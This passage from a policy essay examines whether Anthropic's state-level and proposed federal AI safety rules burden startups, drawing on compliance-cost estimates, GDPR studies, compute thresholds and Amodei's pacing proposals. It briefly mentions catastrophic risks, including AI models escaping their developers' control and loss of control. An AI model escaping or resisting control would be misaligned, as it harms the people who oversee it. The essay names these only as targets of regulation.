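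Sacks could also argue that Anthropic's warnings frightened legislators into regulating AI in general. The number of state AI bills nearly doubled in 2025, after Amodei and others had warned publicly of catastrophe for years. But legislators wrote mostly about fake pornography, children's chatbots, insurance and hiring, when bills prompted by those warnings should have been mainly about catastrophe. This doesn't refute the argument, because fear can spread from one subject to another. However, ChatGPT also brought AI to hundreds of millions of people in the same years, which would have produced many bills even if Anthropic had said nothing.

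Researchers could gather better evidence by searching committee hearings for references to Anthropic's warnings, asking sponsors what prompted their bills, or checking whether legislators who had met the company wrote different bills from those who had not. The clearest outside influence on the states in 2026 may be the White House. In his December order, Trump promised to leave child safety and data centre laws alone, and Brennen found that states then shifted towards both subjects, though he thinks both would have attracted attention anyway. By July, 29 states had passed an AI law, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025.

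## What is the evidence that such laws hurt startups?

State AI laws probably cost some startups money, but the evidence is stronger for laws on particular uses of AI, such as hiring software and chatbots, than for frontier laws like SB 53. The best studies are of other kinds of regulation. They suggest that a costly law can hurt small companies when it applies to them, and that exemptions help keep their costs down. Direct evidence about AI laws is mostly prediction, and one example critics give of a startup crushed by America's AI rules is based on projects in China, Europe and Japan.

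### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small company

Compliance work that hardly varies with a company's size burdens the smallest companies most, as Sacks argued about filings in many states. Reading a law, determining whether it applies and writing the required documents may take a company with ten employees nearly as much work as one with 5,000.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* from August 2025 gives a realistic estimate of the cost of new rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions. The agency expected a small business to pay $16,377 a year and a typical business $20,431, only 25 per cent more, so most of the cost seems to be fixed.

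Suppose each employee costs $200,000 a year. The smaller company would then spend 0.8 per cent of its $2 million payroll on these rules. The larger company, at the typical figure, would spend 0.002 per cent of its $1 billion payroll. The smaller company's share is about 400 times larger. A company with 5,000 employees might well pay more than a typical one, but even if it paid ten times as much, the smaller company's share would still be 40 times larger.

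Differing state rules multiply the cost of compliance. If complying in the first state costs F, and each additional state adds a fraction d of that cost, complying in n states costs F × (1 + d × (n − 1)). The table applies this formula to 20 states. In the middle row, each additional state adds a fifth of the original cost (d = 0.2). In the last row, the states' rules have nothing in common, so each additional state adds the full cost (d = 1).

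| | 10 employees | 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| One state | $16,000 (0.8% of payroll) | $20,000 (0.002%) |
| 20 states with similar rules | $79,000 (3.9%) | $98,000 (0.01%) |
| 20 states with unrelated rules | $328,000 (16%) | $409,000 (0.04%) |

Twenty unrelated laws could cost a small startup more than one employee's salary, an expense that would be negligible for a large company. The number of laws matters much less if they are similar, as the three frontier laws are.

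The California figures may overstate the cost to startups. The agency put the total cost at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses, or about $9,200 a year each, which is less than half its figure for a typical business. The rules also apply only above certain thresholds, so many companies with ten employees would not be covered. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the projected total was $10 billion before the agency's final changes. On the official form, the agency gave the number of businesses the rules would eliminate as "unknown".

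The calculation assumes that the law applies to the small company. If an exemption removes the duty, the company pays only to check that it is exempt.

### What happened under Europe's data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, sets rules for how companies collect, store and delete personal data. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its global revenue for breaking them. As the economist Jiménez Hernández notes, the GDPR has no minimum size threshold, so its effects show what a demanding law can do when small companies have to follow it.

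Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared about 21,700 venture capital deals in the EU and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. Relative to US deals, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 per cent after GDPR took effect, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent.

Those are large effects, but the data cover only the first four months. The comparison may also exaggerate them, because any money that investors moved from Europe to the United States would have lowered the European figures and raised the American ones. The results by age are also puzzling, because fixed costs alone should have hurt the oldest companies least. The number of deals fell by 19 per cent for companies up to three years old and by 30 per cent for companies older than nine, with no clear change for those in between.

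The published version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, adds that the effects were considerably smaller between the law's enactment in 2016 and its start in 2018 than afterwards. When Sacks wrote his post, SB 53 had likewise been signed but was not yet in force. If American investors behave as they did in Europe, any harm from SB 53 by then was probably small.

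A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that in the European industries that depended most on data, funding rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2 per cent relative to less exposed industries. Some of the damage may therefore have come from investors' reluctance to judge companies under an unfamiliar foreign law. A Californian investor considering a startup in Colorado has less reason for such reluctance.

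*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by 47 per cent. It estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. The number of apps began falling almost two months before the law took effect, and there was no similar drop in Apple's store. This is a strong objection to the figure for lost apps. It is weaker against the fall in new apps, although Google had also changed how it reviewed and ranked them.

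Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and Google's clear-out is less likely to have distorted those results. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey is good evidence that the law stopped some products, although developers may blame a law for decisions they would have made anyway, and the survey missed those who had gone out of business.

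Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, measured the cost more directly, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They compared European companies with similar American ones and estimated that the law raised the cost of using data by 22 per cent on average. The increase was 29 per cent for the smallest fifth of companies and 14 per cent for the largest fifth. But data is a small part of most companies' expenses, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6 per cent for software companies and less in other industries.

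This estimate leaves out the one-time cost of lawyers and new systems, the fixed cost that would hurt a small company most. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. By those figures, large companies pay about 41 times as much, so compliance costs grow with company size, though probably more slowly than revenue.

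The law also replaced national rules that differed from country to country, much as Sacks wants Congress to replace differing state laws. Startups still faced higher costs because the single standard was demanding. Preemption would help American startups only if the federal law were light enough or exempted them.

The European studies make it plausible that a broad AI law would reduce investment in startups and raise their costs. But they are a poor guide to the effects of SB 53, because it imposes no duties on most startups.

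### What happens when laws exempt small companies

Business groups often say that regulation burdens small companies most. A study published by the National Association of Manufacturers (2023) estimated that federal regulation cost $3.079 trillion in 2022 and concluded that the cost fell disproportionately on small businesses.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) came to a different conclusion in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They used government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014, and rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each related to regulation. They then calculated the share of each company's wage bill spent on regulatory tasks. The average was between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

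Companies with about 500 employees spent the highest share of their wages on compliance. Their share was 47 per cent higher than that of the smallest companies and 18 per cent higher than that of the largest. The smallest companies spent the lowest share, about 20 per cent lower than that of the largest.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute this partly to exemptions for small companies. As a company grows, it loses its exemptions and its costs rise, until it is large enough to save money by hiring specialists. They found no evidence that softer enforcement explained the difference.

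This is the best evidence for Amodei's side, because it suggests that exemptions protect small companies in practice. But the study does not separately measure the cost of learning about a law, and it leaves out payments to outside lawyers. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, the researchers cite surveys in which outside advisers account for less than a tenth of compliance costs. Those surveys covered finance and manufacturing, and a startup without its own lawyer probably depends much more on outside advice. The study also covers only companies that existed, so it cannot count founders who gave up before starting one.

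The rising cost for companies with up to 500 employees also suggests a risk for successful startups. They will grow through that range and may lose their exemptions just as they are trying to catch up with larger rivals. SB 53 delays this problem for a long time because its stricter duties begin only above $500 million in revenue.

### The case of PerceptIn

James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, who work on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, open *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Fortune, 2026) with PerceptIn, a self-driving startup. They write that it budgeted $10,000 for complying with America's AI regulations, that compliance actually cost more than $344,000 per project, and that the company had gone out of business two months earlier.

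The figures are three years older than the article. Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, published them when they were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive. They describe three projects, none of them in the United States:

- In China, there were no detailed testing standards, so PerceptIn paid $25,000 a month for a site where it could test its vehicles and demonstrate them to officials.
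- In a European city, officials wanted a plan for 40 risky situations. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 days of work and $10,000, but the process took 400 days of work and $200,000.
- In Japan, the company spent $500,000 over two years, much of it on publicity, to win the government's confidence.

The $10,000 budget was for the European project, while $344,000 was the company's average across its deployments. The costs came from putting driverless vehicles on the road, and the paper appeared more than a year before Colorado passed its AI law. Richardson and Tanenblatt give no evidence that state AI laws caused the company to close.

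They also cite "Harvard Kennedy School researchers" for the finding that tripling a startup's fixed compliance costs would turn a 13 per cent profit margin into a 7 per cent loss. The same numbers appear in Wu and Liu's paper, so the article's two most striking pieces of evidence seem to come from the same two executives. (Liu has a master's degree in public administration from Harvard.) The finding comes from a simulation, which illustrates how a fixed cost works but does not measure the cost of any law. Wu and Liu imagined a startup with $2 million in revenue and raised its fixed compliance costs from $200,000 to $600,000 a year.

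PerceptIn may well have suffered from unpredictable regulators. But Wu and Liu wanted a new AI agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, to set clear standards, and Sacks opposes creating a new AI agency.

### Official estimates and testimony

California's legislature did not estimate what SB 53 would cost companies. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) covers only the state's own expenses, such as about $2 million a year for the Department of Justice. The committee's job is to estimate state costs, so the omission does not suggest that companies' costs would be low. The committee also examined a stricter version than the final law, which included yearly independent audits from 2030.

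The testimony is mostly about broader bills. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* quotes Governor Glenn Youngkin, who explained that he vetoed Virginia's AI bill because he thought it would be especially onerous for startups without large legal departments. Connecticut's chief innovation officer told legislators that the cost of complying with a similar bill could deter people from starting companies there. Both officials are more credible than a trade group because neither was a lobbyist for startups, but they were predicting the effects of bills that did not become law.

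The startup lobby Engine itself described the harm as still to come. In *Senate considers next steps for AI policy*, published in September 2025, it warned of a "looming patchwork" that was "poised to undermine" startups' competitiveness. A month later, Sacks wrote that the harm was already happening.

The App Association, a trade group for software developers, warned of a high risk of disruption for small businesses but conceded that "the full economic impact remains uncertain", according to S&P Global.

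Few of these sources are disinterested, and the most dramatic figures come from those with the most at stake.

| Source | Who paid for it or has an interest | Value as evidence about AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Part of the money came from two outside groups, Data Catalyst and the NET Institute | Good for laws without exemptions, but short-term |
| Janßen and colleagues | A German state government funded some of the authors | Fair; the survey is more convincing than the app count |
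| Demirer and colleagues | US government grants supported one author; another works for Microsoft | Good on running costs, silent on one-time costs |
| Trebbi and colleagues | University researchers using confidential data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics | The best on exemptions, but the data end in 2014 |
| National Association of Manufacturers | Lobbies for manufacturers | Weak |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Wrote the rules whose cost it estimated | Useful for the rough size of a cost |
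| Wu and Liu | Ran the company they describe | Weak for American laws |
| Engine | Lobbies for startups | Useful on what startups object to, but without cost figures |

### Do exemptions protect startups?

Frazier reported that some startups deny such laws hurt them, but Engine thinks the frontier laws still affect startups that build on the largest models. According to S&P Global, Engine's policy experts said New York's RAISE Act would make it harder for startups to build AI products by requiring audits of the underlying models and transparency about them. The final act does not require audits.

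The frontier laws could affect startups that build on Claude by raising Anthropic's prices. Suppose, as a deliberately high guess, that complying with all three state laws cost Anthropic $50 million a year. That would be 0.08 per cent of the $65 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by August 2026. If Anthropic passed the whole cost on to its customers, a startup that spent $500,000 a year on Claude would pay about $385 more.

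Delays could hurt a startup more than higher prices. A company that has promised its customers a new feature may lose those customers if the model it needs arrives three months late. But none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for permission to release a model.

The exemption argument is much weaker for broader state laws, because many of them regulate a product whatever the size of the company that sells it. Engine's mid-2026 review of state legislation gives several examples:

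- Oregon's chatbot law lets individuals sue companies directly. Engine fears that this will invite bad-faith claims against small companies.
- Tennessee's law on training chatbots allows $150,000 in damages as well as criminal penalties. One such award would equal 7.5 per cent of the payroll of the ten-person company in the calculation above.
- Georgia's law covers chatbots inside other products, with no exemption for them.
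- A California bill, AB 412, would make developers keep a database of all the copyrighted material in their training data. Engine says startups have neither the technology nor the money to do this.

The threat of a lawsuit under these laws may matter more than the paperwork. A large company can treat an occasional damages award as a normal expense, but a small one may have to abandon the product. Engine also lists "tutors, translators, customer service tools, and productivity assistants" among the products that chatbot laws can now reach, so the risk extends well beyond companies that sell companion chatbots.

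Richardson and Tanenblatt use hiring software as an example of how different rules can accumulate. They write that the same tool might have to meet California's rules on record-keeping and bias testing, Colorado's rules on impact assessments, and New York City's requirement for an independent audit. This is a better example than PerceptIn, because a small startup could plausibly sell such a tool in all three places. But they overstated the burden, because Colorado's requirement never took effect.

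Sacks called all of this "the state regulatory frenzy" in his post. The evidence supports him best on laws about hiring and chatbots, and least on frontier laws, the ones Anthropic campaigned for.

### Does the AI investment boom refute the charge?

Investors have kept putting very large sums into American AI companies while states have passed these laws. This doesn't show that the laws do no harm, because investment could have grown even faster without them. If rising demand would have increased funding for AI startups by 60 per cent in a year, and state laws reduced the resulting total by 10 per cent, funding would still have grown by 44 per cent, and the total alone would not reveal the loss.

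A fall in funding would not prove Sacks right either, since higher interest rates or disappointing products could also cause one.

Total funding is a poor measure of how small companies are doing, because a few very large deals account for much of the money. In Jia and colleagues' data from 2017 and 2018, the average deal was worth about $22 million, but the median American deal only $3 million. A quarter with record funding could therefore be a bad one for most startups. Counting new companies would help, but it wouldn't show whether the laws had led founders to choose less regulated products.

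A better test would compare startups that sell products covered by the new laws, such as hiring tools, with startups that don't, before and after the laws take effect. Jin and colleagues used a similar design when they compared industries that depended heavily on data with those that did not. Comparing startups by home state would work less well, because a company in Texas has to follow Tennessee's chatbot law if it has users in Tennessee. Researchers will also need more time, because SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws already in force.

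## Would Anthropic's 2026 federal proposal reach smaller companies?

Anthropic's federal proposal would reach very few startups if Congress kept both conditions for coverage. A developer would have to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research. Sacks has attacked the compute threshold, which is low by 2026 standards and gets cheaper to reach every year, but the revenue or spending condition would keep almost all small companies out. The proposal would still cover some companies that escape California's stricter duties, namely model startups that have raised billions of dollars and successful application companies that begin to train their own models.

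### Who the Advanced AI Framework covers

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026, mainly with the federal government in mind. Anthropic (2026) set the compute threshold at a tenth of the figure in the three state laws and combined it with a test of the company's size. If C is the computation used to train a model, R is annual "AI-derived revenue" and S is annual spending on AI research and development, the rule is:

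covered if C > 10^25 FLOP and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

A company that fails either half of the test has no duties under the Framework. This is less demanding than SB 53, which puts a few duties on anyone who trains above 10^26 FLOP, regardless of revenue. If a federal law like this replaced the state laws, a lab with a very large model and little money would have fewer obligations than it has now. The rival House draft similarly adds a revenue threshold to the basic definition of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

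The spending condition makes the Framework stricter than SB 53 for some startups. A laboratory with billions in investment but no sales has only the lighter duties under SB 53, but the Framework would cover it fully once it spent more than $1 billion in a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, had argued for this kind of trigger, based on a company's spending on AI research or computing rather than the features of a particular model.

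Anthropic did not define "AI-derived revenue", so a startup that takes in $600 million and pays $400 million of it to Anthropic to use Claude would presumably count the full $600 million. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, but Anthropic did not say whether the spending figure would too.

A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, though Anthropic did not make clear whether the agency could change them itself. Anthropic also suggested that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on what a model can do, because training a dangerous model may come to require less computation. Small startups that develop models would remain exempt because of their size if a capability test replaced only the compute threshold, but a test that also replaced the money condition could cover a ten-person laboratory with a clever training method.

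### What a covered company would have to do

The Framework deals with four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. Covered companies would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, much as large developers already do in California. They would also have to:

- publish a report at least every six months on the risks from all their models;
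- engage an independent evaluator, give it unredacted reports and access to their most capable models, and let it publish its own review;
- protect their models and training systems against both outsiders and their own staff, and regularly test those defences;
- certify each year that they are following their safety framework.

Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, which favours smaller companies, but the cost of complying would not shrink in the same way. If complying cost $5 million a year, it would take 1 per cent of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales and 0.008 per cent at Anthropic. The security duty could cost more than all the reports together, because even a fairly small developer may own a model that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal.

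Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block or deter dangerous models, and offered several ways to do it. In the main version, an agency could act if a company skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already on the market. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first and forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk. Anthropic acknowledged in its summary of the proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that this power would go beyond current law and the bills then before Congress.

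### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, describing the draft as a translation of the Framework's ideas into legislative language. The draft therefore probably kept both conditions for coverage, but Cimino did not say so, and the public argument has been about the 10^25 figure. Without the money condition, the bill would cover any company, including a startup, that could pay for a training run of that size, and Sacks would be largely right.

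The draft gave the government a much weaker blocking power than the Framework might suggest. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

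Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Safety advocates thought the draft served Anthropic's interests, but the features they disliked would also save money for any smaller developer the draft covered. Such a company would probably find it cheaper to comply with than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July and which includes standards and licensing for evaluators.

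Hashim also criticised the draft for its rigidity. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. This is odd because Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules when it endorsed SB 53. For startups, though, the restriction removes a common fear that new regulators will gradually expand their powers. If the draft fixed the compute threshold in the same way, officials could not lower it, nor could they raise it as computing became cheaper.

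The preemption clause would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States could still enforce laws on child safety and civil rights. Cimino added that states would keep their whistleblower laws and common-law liability.

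The clause would do little to spare application startups the patchwork of state laws, because most of the laws that bind them would survive. It would mainly help large developers, which now report to several states. After the leak, Cimino promised to leave states a larger role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Amodei later conceded that the clause had been too broad.

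### Sacks's objection to the threshold

Sacks responded the day after the leak with an X post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces the opening. Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

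This argument was more careful than his argument from a year earlier. He now accepted that some rules for frontier companies might be sensible, and he predicted harm instead of claiming that it was already happening.

Sacks returned to the threshold on 30 November, the day Amodei published a new appeal for federal law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he pointed out that 10^25 FLOP is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay to comply with rules meant for far more capable systems, which rich laboratories could more easily afford. He had earlier praised small, focused models for putting pressure on companies like Anthropic by being cheaper and faster.

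Sacks is right that the compute threshold is low. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Many startups will be able to afford that. But the small models he praised are often well below the threshold. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the threshold.

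The European Union's AI Act also uses the 10^25 FLOP figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Act has no revenue threshold for this, so a startup above that figure that sells in Europe may already have duties there while remaining exempt under Anthropic's proposal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the European law, warns that disagreements about scope may look small but have often held up legislation.

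Sacks did not address the money condition in either of these reported criticisms. A threshold 100 times too low would be a serious flaw in a law that used computation alone, but if the law also exempts smaller companies, the flaw matters only for companies that are already large.

### What a training run costs

The $140 million estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP is based on chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and cost $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on the same chips costs a tenth of that, about $14 million.

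Those inputs suit chips a few years old. A newer chip might do twice as much useful work for $3 an hour, which would cut the cost by a quarter. The last column of the table assumes the cost then halves every two years. All the prices are assumptions, and real contracts vary a good deal.

| Size of run | Older chips | Newer chips | Newer chips, three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million |
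| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $104 million | $37 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4 billion | $1.0 billion | $370 million |

These are the costs of one successful run. Companies also pay for experiments, failed runs, data and salaries, so a company that trains a model for $10 million may spend several times that on the whole project. Even so, a startup with a good funding round can already cross the compute threshold, and in three years a modest round may be enough.

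By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $1 billion on newer chips and nothing on staff could perform about 9.6 × 10^26 operations in a year, close to the 10^27 that Sacks associates with leading models. A company that meets the spending condition is therefore working at roughly the scale he calls the frontier. His objection is stronger for companies that qualify through revenue, since $500 million in sales does not show that a company is near the frontier.

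### Three companies under the Framework

Three invented companies show where the Framework differs from SB 53. None of them has a larger affiliate.

| Company | Largest training run | AI revenue | AI research spending | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under the Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal software startup | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million | $50 million | None | None |
| New model laboratory | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | None | $1.2 billion | The lighter ones | All |
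| Maker of a programming tool | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $700 million | $300 million | None | All |

The legal software startup is the kind of startup people usually worry about. It has trained a model above the compute threshold but has no obligations under either set of rules. The Framework would apply only if the company's revenue grew to nearly 17 times its present level.

The new laboratory is a startup only in that it is young and has no sales. It can afford an evaluator, since a $5 million compliance bill would be about 0.4 per cent of its research budget. Delay would be a bigger danger than the cost, because its investors are waiting for a first product.

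Sacks's best example would be the maker of the programming tool, which competes with Claude Code and may also buy models from Anthropic. Training its own model would make it less dependent on its rival and cost about $21 million on newer chips, or 3 per cent of its revenue. But the training run would also bring the company under the Framework. It could stay outside by buying all its models from Anthropic, so the law would slightly favour remaining a customer. If compliance cost $5 million a year, this effect would be small next to the hundreds of millions such a company might pay for models, but an expensive security programme would make it larger.

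The Framework covers companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP, but Anthropic did not explain whether adapting someone else's downloaded model counts as developing one.

### How many companies would qualify?

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* named five companies likely to be covered in June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. That count is probably a little low, because Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA also train models and have the money to meet the second condition. A reasonable guess is that the law would cover eight to twelve American companies now, and perhaps twenty companies in all if it also applied to foreign developers that offer their models in the United States.

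Over three years, the compute threshold will exclude fewer and fewer companies. At $4 million a run, almost any company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford to cross it, so the number covered will depend on how many companies reach that revenue and decide to train a model. If ten American companies were covered at the start and the number doubled every 18 months, it would reach 40 by the end of 2029. Faster growth in AI revenue could raise it towards 100.

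Even 100 would be a tiny share of the industry. Amodei has put the number of startups that use Anthropic's models in the tens of thousands, and most of the companies crossing the line would be large by then. "Most of Silicon Valley" could still prove accurate if measured by workers, because established software companies employ a large part of the Valley's workforce. As those companies add AI to everything they sell, regulators might treat most of their revenue as AI-derived. Sacks would then be right about the size of the companies covered, but the proposal still wouldn't do the damage to startups that he claims.

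His prediction would also come true if Congress dropped the money condition or let an agency lower it. Startups would therefore gain more from setting that condition in the statute than from raising the compute threshold.

### Would a higher threshold help startups or Anthropic?

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to criticism of the threshold by disclosing that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a lower threshold would affect Anthropic more.

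His reasoning is correct but limited. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, such as California's, most of those models are not frontier models, and Anthropic owes no transparency report when it releases them. A threshold of 10^25 could cover them. A threshold of 10^27, where Sacks places the leading models, would exempt more of Anthropic's models than California's does. Judging by McCandlish's figure, Sacks also seems to have exaggerated the gap. If most Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold of 10^25, and only the very largest models could be 100 times above it.

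But the disclosure also shows how cheap a competitive model has become. If Anthropic can train much of its range for less than about $140 million a model, so can a well-funded rival. The compute threshold will not exempt that rival, so it would have to rely on the money condition until it started to succeed.

The disclosure may matter more in California, which reviews SB 53's definitions every year and has an obvious reason to look at a threshold that misses most Claude models. If the state lowered it to 10^25 FLOP, the change would affect startups more than the same threshold would in Anthropic's proposal, because SB 53's lighter duties apply regardless of revenue. A small company that spent $10 million on a training run would then have to meet those duties.

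That change would undo a concession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the ways legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents.

### A "DMV for AI"

In August, two months before the draft leaked, Sacks complained about a "DMV for AI" in which models would queue for approval. That wait could bankrupt a startup with only a few months of cash, even if the test itself were free.

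In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published with the Framework, Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model for regulating AI. That agency must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Amodei wanted frontier models to be tested and audited, and wanted the government to block or reverse a release that failed to meet high standards. He mentioned a compute threshold but no exemption based on revenue or spending. Anyone who read only the essay could reasonably expect something like the queue Sacks described.

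The Framework, by contrast, would not require a company to get permission to release a model. The company's evaluator would review its latest six-monthly report, and the agency would step in only if it found a violation. Under the leaked draft, the government would have to go to court to stop a release, so if anyone had to wait, it would mainly be the government.

Covered companies could still have to wait for evaluators. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", yet covered companies would have to be using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. If there were five qualified evaluators and each took two months per review, they could complete 30 reviews a year. Ten covered companies with two reports each would need 20 reviews, but 40 companies would need 80. Evaluators might well serve Google before a new laboratory. Under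 the main version of the Framework, a missing review is a violation, and the agency could respond by stopping the company's next model.

This is a weakness in the proposal, though it would affect only startups big enough to meet the financial threshold. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding to increase the supply of evaluators. The draft would reduce the problem more crudely, by letting evaluators certify themselves.

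Sacks warned that China would not accept such constraints. Kahn replied that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some matters, such as labelling AI-generated content. This is only a partial answer, because a labelling rule shows that China is willing to regulate AI but does not delay a model for months.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses them one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. They were not yet a bill. In October, Cimino had explained that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working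 out whether it could turn them into law.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it in its own AI research. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days voluntarily. A company could keep using its previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the new model's extra speed. If the new model made research 20 per cent faster, a company that waited 60 days would lose the equivalent of 12 days' work at the old speed.

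The loss adds up over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

Little of this would affect an application startup. The wait applies to a developer's internal research, so Anthropic could still sell the new model to its customers unless it also chose to delay the release.

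A smaller model developer could gain if the rule applied only to the leading developers. If the rule delayed Anthropic by 126 days and did not delay a laboratory 180 days behind it, the gap would shrink to 54 days. In practice the gap would shrink by less, because trailing laboratories learn from the leaders' products and would have less to learn from.

The result depends on how a statute defines "much stronger". If it compares a new model with the best on the market, a laboratory that is catching up never has to wait. That laboratory might have to wait more often than Anthropic if the statute instead compares the model with the company's own previous one, because companies that start behind tend to improve in bigger jumps. Amodei said in August that a slowdown should not apply to developers who are catching up, which fits only the first definition.

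Some of Amodei's critics want measures that would be much harder on small developers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause that applied to everyone would preserve the leaders' advantage while it lasted, and a startup without revenue would probably run out of money before Anthropic did.

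Evaluators inside the company could also be a heavier burden on a small laboratory. Each would need access, explanations and employees' time, and a team of six would equal a tenth of the staff at a laboratory of 60 people but would hardly stand out at a company with thousands. If lawmakers turn the November principles into a bill, the money condition will therefore matter even more to startups than it does in the June Framework.

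## Would Anthropic's stance on open-weight models raise startups' costs?

Anthropic has not asked for a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, or for limits on the startups that use them. It does want the government to crack down on Chinese developers that copy its models, and to test the most capable models before release. Either policy could raise startups' costs if it cut off the cheap Chinese models many of them now use. But in 2026 the threats to restrict these models came from the Trump administration and two Republican House committee chairmen.

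### Why startups use downloadable models

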